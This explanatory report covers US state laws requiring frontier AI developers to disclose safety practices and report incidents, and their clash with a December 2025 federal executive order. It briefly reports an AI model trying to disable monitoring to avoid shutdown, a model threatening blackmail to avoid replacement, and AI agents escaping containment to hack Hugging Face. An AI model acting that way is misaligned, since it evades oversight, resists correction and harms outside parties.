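# Mandatory Safety Disclosure for Frontier AI Developers and Its Conflict with Federal Policy

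## What is the dispute over AI safety disclosure about?

Safety disclosure laws for frontier AI require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they test for and manage the risk of catastrophe, and to report serious incidents to a state office. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted their own. Congress has passed no comparable law, but since December 2025 the federal executive branch has had a policy of challenging state AI laws it considers too burdensome. That policy may extend to laws that mainly require companies to publish information.

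Part of the dispute is about American federalism and would arise with any new industry. States can regulate businesses to protect their residents without federal permission, so a company that sells across the country can face a different rule in each state. When federal and state law conflict, federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution also limits states directly, for example by restricting when a government may compel speech.

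According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), President Donald Trump acted against the state laws to spare businesses from complying with the laws of many states, which he said threatened America's competitive advantage over other nations. Investors in technology startups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had urged him to act. Critics from both parties and from civil liberties and consumer groups worried that a ban on state regulation would favor large AI companies that already face little oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

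### Frontier models and safety testing

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data and suited to many different uses, such as writing software or summarising research. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. Progress has come mostly from scaling, which means putting more resources into training. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, therefore equated the frontier with the models that take the most computing power to train. SB 53 sets the legal threshold at 10^26 computing operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) toward the total. Computing power measures danger only indirectly, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

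Safety testers in this field want to know whether a model could give a novice real help in making a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it might act against the people who are supposed to control it. Their work has little to do with ordinary factual errors.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) uses Anthropic's own documents to trace how a test result can lead to a safeguard. Anthropic had decided in advance that a model would need stricter protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these protections. In May, it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model required them. In the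 same period, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

Evaluators also test for loss of control. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal, along with signs that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. OpenAI reported that the model tried to deactivate the monitoring in 5% of cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 4 information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Researchers staged these situations, and Bommasani and colleagues thought the behaviour they reviewed was unlikely to show an immediate risk. They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which may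 make reassuring results less reliable.

Lawmakers had to decide how to respond to worrying but incomplete evidence. Early restrictions might prove useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers waited for better evidence, it might be too late for restrictions to help. Disclosure appealed to people in California partly because it produces evidence before anyone has settled how large the danger is.

### Disclosure before the laws

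Developers were publishing some of this evidence before any American law required it, usually in a system card, or model card. A company releases this document alongside a new model to describe the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Several companies also wrote safety frameworks, which apply to their models in general. A framework lists the capabilities the company would regard as dangerous and the steps it will take if a model turns out to have them.

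Governments encouraged public reporting through voluntary commitments. The Biden administration and the G7 group of large economies each obtained such commitments from companies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which further emphasized public transparency. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that pledged to test their models and establish safety protocols.

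Developers' disclosures were patchy. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores measure openness, so a developer with a low score may still be careful, but outsiders have no good way to find out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also saw a problem with model cards that "vary widely in detail and depth", because differences in documentation alone can make some models look inherently safer than others.

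Enforcement was also at issue. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills at the centre of this history, called the large companies' promises admirable but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely and implement a written safety protocol. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk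 remained, the developer could not have released the model.

The bill would have required developers to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and of yearly reports by outside auditors, but its penalties show that it was mainly about preventing harm. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

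Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of where the model was used. He left room for state regulation, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on empirical evidence and science.

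Newsom turned to a working group for that evidence. Its co-leads were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, endorsed no particular bill and described their approach as "trust but verify". In their view, policy should draw on what developers know, because they know their models best, but outsiders need a way to check it. The report therefore recommended independent evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

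Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry as a cautionary example. Cigarette companies held evidence that their products were harmful, publicly cast doubt on it for decades, and released much of it only when litigation forced them to. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should obtain companies' internal findings early, and that publication alone is insufficient because a company can distort how the public interprets the evidence.

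The working group also acknowledged that disclosure can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and that reporting duties "may compel speech". It argued that the industry's practices were still so immature that companies could become more open with little or no harm to these other interests. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it does not settle the constitutional question, because a judge deciding whether a statute unlawfully compels speech must apply legal tests that the working group did not attempt to apply.

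In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the new duties would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all large developers would compete on equal terms. Legislators then narrowed the bill further. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach". It had lost much of the verification the working group had called for, but it kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

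The change in legal design matters more to the federal dispute than the lower penalties. Under SB 1047, the state would have set a standard of care, and officials and courts would have judged whether a developer met it. SB 53 instead requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The state specifies which topics a framework must address but does not set a level of safety that the model must reach.

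### The December 2025 order

Federal policy was moving in the opposite direction. A January 2025 executive order called for removing barriers to American AI leadership. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan urged the government not to direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, as Skadden recounted in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025). Republicans in Congress also tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from a budget bill, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

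With Congress unwilling to act, the president turned to an executive order. In November his administration circulated a six-page draft titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which Hendrix (2025) described in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It is not a statute and cannot displace state law on its own. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) stressed that the order does not purport to preempt anything. It tells federal officials to take steps that might lead to preemption later or make states more hesitant to regulate AI.

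The Federal Register's text of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's official title, has nine sections. Section 1 contains three complaints about state regulation:

- Fifty states with fifty sets of rules create a patchwork that makes compliance harder, particularly for startups.
- State laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". The example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which according to the order may force models to produce false results so as to avoid different treatment of, or effects on, protected groups.
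- Some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders and so intrude on interstate commerce.

Section 2 makes it U.S. policy to sustain the country's AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Later sections assign the tasks for carrying out this policy.

Section 3 of the order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The order names two possible grounds for these suits, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and also allows challenges to laws the Attorney General considers unlawful for any other reason. The task force still needs a legal argument that a court will accept, because a judge cannot strike down a state law only for conflicting with the president's policy.

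Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, including a list of "onerous" ones. Much of the rest of the order depends on this list.

The first consequence of a law being listed is that its state could lose federal broadband money. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. By the estimate Bullock gave, more than $21 billion of this will end up as "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks. Section 5 directs the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for these funds, as far as federal law allows. The Markup reported that California had a potential $1.8 billion in BEAD funding at stake, but the state had already committed much of it to projects that will bring internet access to more than 300,000 people.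 Because the condition covers only non-deployment money, the amount actually at risk may be much smaller.

The same section directs every federal agency to look for discretionary grants it could withhold. A state could keep such a grant if it had no conflicting AI law, or if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce one while receiving the money. Bullock considered section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, and expected it to put more pressure on some states than others. Smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York are rich enough to forgo it and keep their laws.

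Section 6 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telecommunications, to open a proceeding within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. The FCC must consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to issue a policy statement about deception. The reasoning is roughly that a state law that makes a model give an untrue answer makes the company deceive its users, which federal law forbids, so federal law overrides the state law.

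Section 8 requires two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would create a uniform federal framework and preempt conflicting state laws. Their proposal may not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Officials may add "other topics" to these exceptions, but safety disclosure by frontier developers is not among those named. Bullock also pointed out that the exceptions bind only the drafters of the proposal, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Section 9 contains administrative provisions, including a reminder that officials must carry out the order consistently with existing law.

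### Two tests for two kinds of law

Section 4 matters most for safety disclosure. It requires Commerce's evaluation to identify, at a minimum, state laws "that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". The evaluation must also identify state laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

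Both tests appear in a single sentence of the order. The first concerns a model's answers to its users, and the second concerns what a company tells the public or the government. A law fails the first test if it makes the model's answers change. This report calls such a law an output rule, and also uses the term for laws that only give a developer a legal reason to change the answers. A law that requires a developer to publish or report information is a disclosure rule. A company could comply with a pure disclosure rule by posting a document on its website, without changing any of its model's answers.

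The legal objections differ accordingly. An opponent of an output rule would have to show that it forces a model to give a false answer in place of a true one. The order does not define "truthful outputs", and the phrase can be hard to apply. If a safety law leads a developer to train its model to refuse questions about making a pathogen, the refusal contains no falsehood, but the user no longer receives an answer that may have been accurate. SB 1047 could well have had that effect, because it would have required developers to prevent their models from enabling critical harm. A narrower question is whether SB 53 could have it indirectly, by holding developers to the safeguards in their own published frameworks.

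The dispute over disclosure rules is about when a government may make a company speak, not about the accuracy of the model. The second test covers only disclosure rules that would violate the Constitution. If the Commerce Department finds that a law does so, that finding is an official's opinion and does not invalidate the law. But the two tests are a minimum, so Commerce could also call a constitutional disclosure law "onerous" simply because it thinks the burden is too great.

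Colorado's law mixes the categories. It requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and it adds a long list of documentation duties. The duty of care may give a company reason to change a system's outputs. Bullock thinks the law is bad but doubted that it requires any untruthful output, because it prohibits only discrimination that is already unlawful. Lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), thought the "truthful outputs" language in section 7 probably refers to this statute. Bullock thought the FCC's instruction in section 6 was probably directed at SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

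The final order names neither of those two laws, though the November draft had named California's. A copy of the draft that circulated online as *Rumored Trump EO* called it a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" founded on "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk. By December that passage was gone and only the criticism of Colorado remained. Bullock took the deletion as a small concession. He estimated that the administration's acting against SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

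## What does California require frontier developers to disclose?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*). Developers must publish some of the required information on their websites and send the rest confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own ways of managing risk and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind their choices.

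### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers and puts extra duties on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the model qualifies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

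The definition includes companies that have only begun training a frontier model, so some duties can start months before there is a product. It also depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a startup that lightly adapts another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer. It does not depend on where the company or its computers are.

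A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and revenue from any line of business counts. A small frontier developer owned by a big retailer would therefore count as large.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, add risk summaries to their transparency reports, send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

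These thresholds may soon be out of date. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change which developers were covered by issuing regulations.

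### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, through a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

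- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both the scale of the harm and its cause matter. If an ordinary model error in a drug-dosing system killed 60 patients, the death toll would be high enough, but the error probably wouldn't match anything on the list. Thousands of small frauds that together cost $1 billion might not qualify either, because the damage has to come from one incident.

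The cyberattack clause applies only when a model acts without meaningful human supervision, so it might not cover an attack on a power grid if a criminal gang directed the model through each step. The weapons clause has no such limit, so it covers a model that helps a person who remains in charge throughout.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form in a public source other than a foundation model. A chatbot therefore does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a chemistry textbook. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

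### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that applies to its frontier models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

1. how it takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
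3. the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. when it will update the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numerical values that determine how a model responds, from tampering and theft;
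8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, so a developer could presumably address the use of outside parties by saying it uses none.

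The same sentence of the law also requires the developer to comply with its framework, which makes the framework binding. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having an outside laboratory test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test for one model, it breaks California law. A competitor that never made this commitment can legally release a similar model without the test.

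Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. If a framework commits the company to consult outside experts "where appropriate", the Attorney General will find it hard to prove a violation. But publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness, because anyone can compare one company's commitments with another's.

The duty to comply can also indirectly affect how a model answers. If a company's framework says its model will refuse certain questions, the company has a legal reason to keep those refusals, even though the state did not choose them.

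A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it where appropriate. If it makes a material change, such as dropping a safeguard, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not stop a company from weakening its framework, and it does not require advance notice of changes.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages, output types (such as text or images), intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is about danger, so a frontier developer below the revenue threshold can meet this duty without publishing any safety tests.

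A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow the framework for that model.

Because the law requires only summaries, readers may not learn which questions the testers used or how the model answered them. A developer can put the required disclosures in a system card, so companies that already published system cards could keep that format. The law encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices but does not require it.

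A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Using the model inside the company does not count as deployment, nor does giving it to an outside group mainly for testing. A developer could therefore use its most capable model internally for months without publishing a transparency report about it.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

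Internal use can be dangerous too, for example when an experimental model has access to the company's code and computers. Large frontier developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give OES in writing.

The words "any assessment" leave the developer some discretion. The law requires the developer to summarize whatever assessments it makes, but does not specify how often it must make them or which tests to include. Those details depend on the framework, which must describe the developer's approach to risks from internal use.

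The public does not see these summaries. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request government documents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents, removing internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements. Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also offers for incident reports.

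### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models to OES. The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which qualify only if harm has already occurred.

| Kind of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
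| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. A developer also would not have to report losing control of a model that then damaged only computer systems, unless the damage was on a catastrophic scale or the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted the actual-harm requirement among the late changes that narrowed the bill.

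The definition has already excluded a prominent case, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A developer must report a model's deception even if it causes no harm, but only if the model deceives the developer, not just a customer or a stranger. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer would not have to report a result like the one from Apollo Research's staged test of o1.

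A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that monitors its models poorly may discover an incident late and report it late. OES's reporting form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can also comply by meeting a federal reporting standard, if OES has formally designated one as equivalent.

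The developer has only 24 hours to notify a suitable authority when an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently. This could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be OES. The law does not make clear whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would send both.

The 24-hour rule covers fewer emergencies than its wording suggests, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights and seemed about to use them to hurt people, the theft would not qualify until someone had died or been injured. Read literally, the rule mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been harmed and others are still in danger, or in which a model has deceived its developer.

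The public can also report incidents to OES. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted.

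OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official listing. The report may show how many incidents developers reported, but it will not identify the companies.

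### False statements and redactions

Besides requiring disclosures, SB 53 restricts what developers may claim. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or legislative testimony.

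A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran a sensible test and reported that its model was safe would have a good defence if it later turned out to be wrong. The exception would not cover a company that sincerely believed its statement but had no reasonable basis for it.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that version to OES or anyone else, so investigators would need to obtain it through other legal powers, such as a subpoena.

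### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders may have trouble learning whether a company follows its framework, so the law protects some employees who would know. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem, rather than to a journalist.

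The whistleblower protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw alarming test results would probably not qualify. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

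California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams who report a suspected violation of law, including SB 53. They have less protection if they report something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible because SB 53 sets no safety standard.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through a workplace notice or in writing every year. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

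In a retaliation lawsuit, the employee must show that protected activity more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, and a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

### Penalties

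The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer for any of these violations:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or producing one that does not comply;
- making a statement that the law prohibits;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts several months counts as one violation or many, which could greatly affect the total. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

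SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but its penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under the law if they fail to do so. Their employees can still sue them for retaliation, because the whistleblower rules are in a different part of the law and apply to every frontier developer.

No agency routinely checks whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argued that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That is largely right, although outsiders can check developers' conduct against their public frameworks. By February 2026 a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, an accusation the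 company disputed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

The California Attorney General can also sue under other laws. When he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited state unfair competition and public nuisance law. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, so a developer that meets every disclosure duty can still be sued over harm its models cause.

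### An example from training to incident

A hypothetical company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. It starts training a frontier model on January 4, 2027, and its engineers begin using the model internally on March 1. It releases the model on June 1 and makes a material change to its framework on August 1. On October 4, the company discovers that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

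| Event | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins, January 4 | Frontier AI framework | Company's website | Already in place when training begins | Yes, with any redactions |
| Internal use begins, March 1 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Release, June 1 | Transparency report, including the risk summaries | Company's website | June 1 | Yes, with any redactions |
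| Framework changes, August 1 | New framework and justification | Company's website | August 31 | Yes, with any redactions |
| Company discovers the deception, October 4 | Critical safety incident report | OES | October 19 | No |
| The same discovery, if life is in imminent danger | Urgent notice | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours | No |

The framework comes first because the company becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training. It does not have to tell the state that training has begun. If it lends the model to outside testers in May, it does not yet have to publish a transparency report, because lending a model for testing does not count as deployment. The company continues to submit the confidential summaries after June for as long as it assesses its own use of the model.

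By October, the public can read the framework, the reasons for changing it and a summary of the tests from before the release. The law does not require anyone to tell the public about the deception. If the company retrains the model to correct the behaviour and releases a substantially modified version, it must publish a new transparency report, but that report need not cover past incidents. OES's next annual report might include the incident in its figures without naming the company.

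### What the law does not require

SB 53 does not require a frontier model to pass any test, and a developer does not need a licence or an official's approval to train or release one. A developer could find that its model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway, unless its own framework or another law prevented it.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not require an outside audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also omits SB 1047's shutdown and pre-training duties and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Cities and counties cannot restore any of these requirements, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic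 risk.

Supporters of a narrow law consider these omissions a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argued that disclosure leaves room for experimentation while the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and gives lawmakers information they can use to write better rules later. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but a weaker reason to keep the law unchanged once that information shows what is going wrong.

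California's government now wants to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November announcement, presented recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

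## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

New York and Illinois took most of their wording from SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. New York adds a regulator that can write further rules, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

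### What New York first passed

The New York legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in damage.

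Developers would also have had to adopt safeguards against that risk and record their tests. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the records had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing procedure, and that developers had to keep them for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

Because of its deployment ban, the 2025 bill required more than disclosure. Officials and courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and a developer might have had to change its model's answers before it could legally release the model.

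Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the December 2025 order, but only once legislators had agreed to rewrite the bill. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

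Senate Bill 8828, the rewrite of the RAISE Act, became law in early 2026. It repealed the entire 2025 text and replaced it with a new article, so most descriptions of the act from 2025 are now wrong. The new article drops the deployment ban and the duty to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The legislature's statement of intent still describes collective safety as depending partly on developers taking "due care", but no operative section requires it.

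Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists three further changes:

- A revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's, replaced a definition of large developers that relied on computing power.
- Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- The start date moved to January 2027.

New York's final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that had appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

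### What New York requires now

The amended act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit in its text. The difference probably matters more in court than in practice, because a developer that offers a model nationwide will almost certainly deploy it in New York. The act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a state research consortium.

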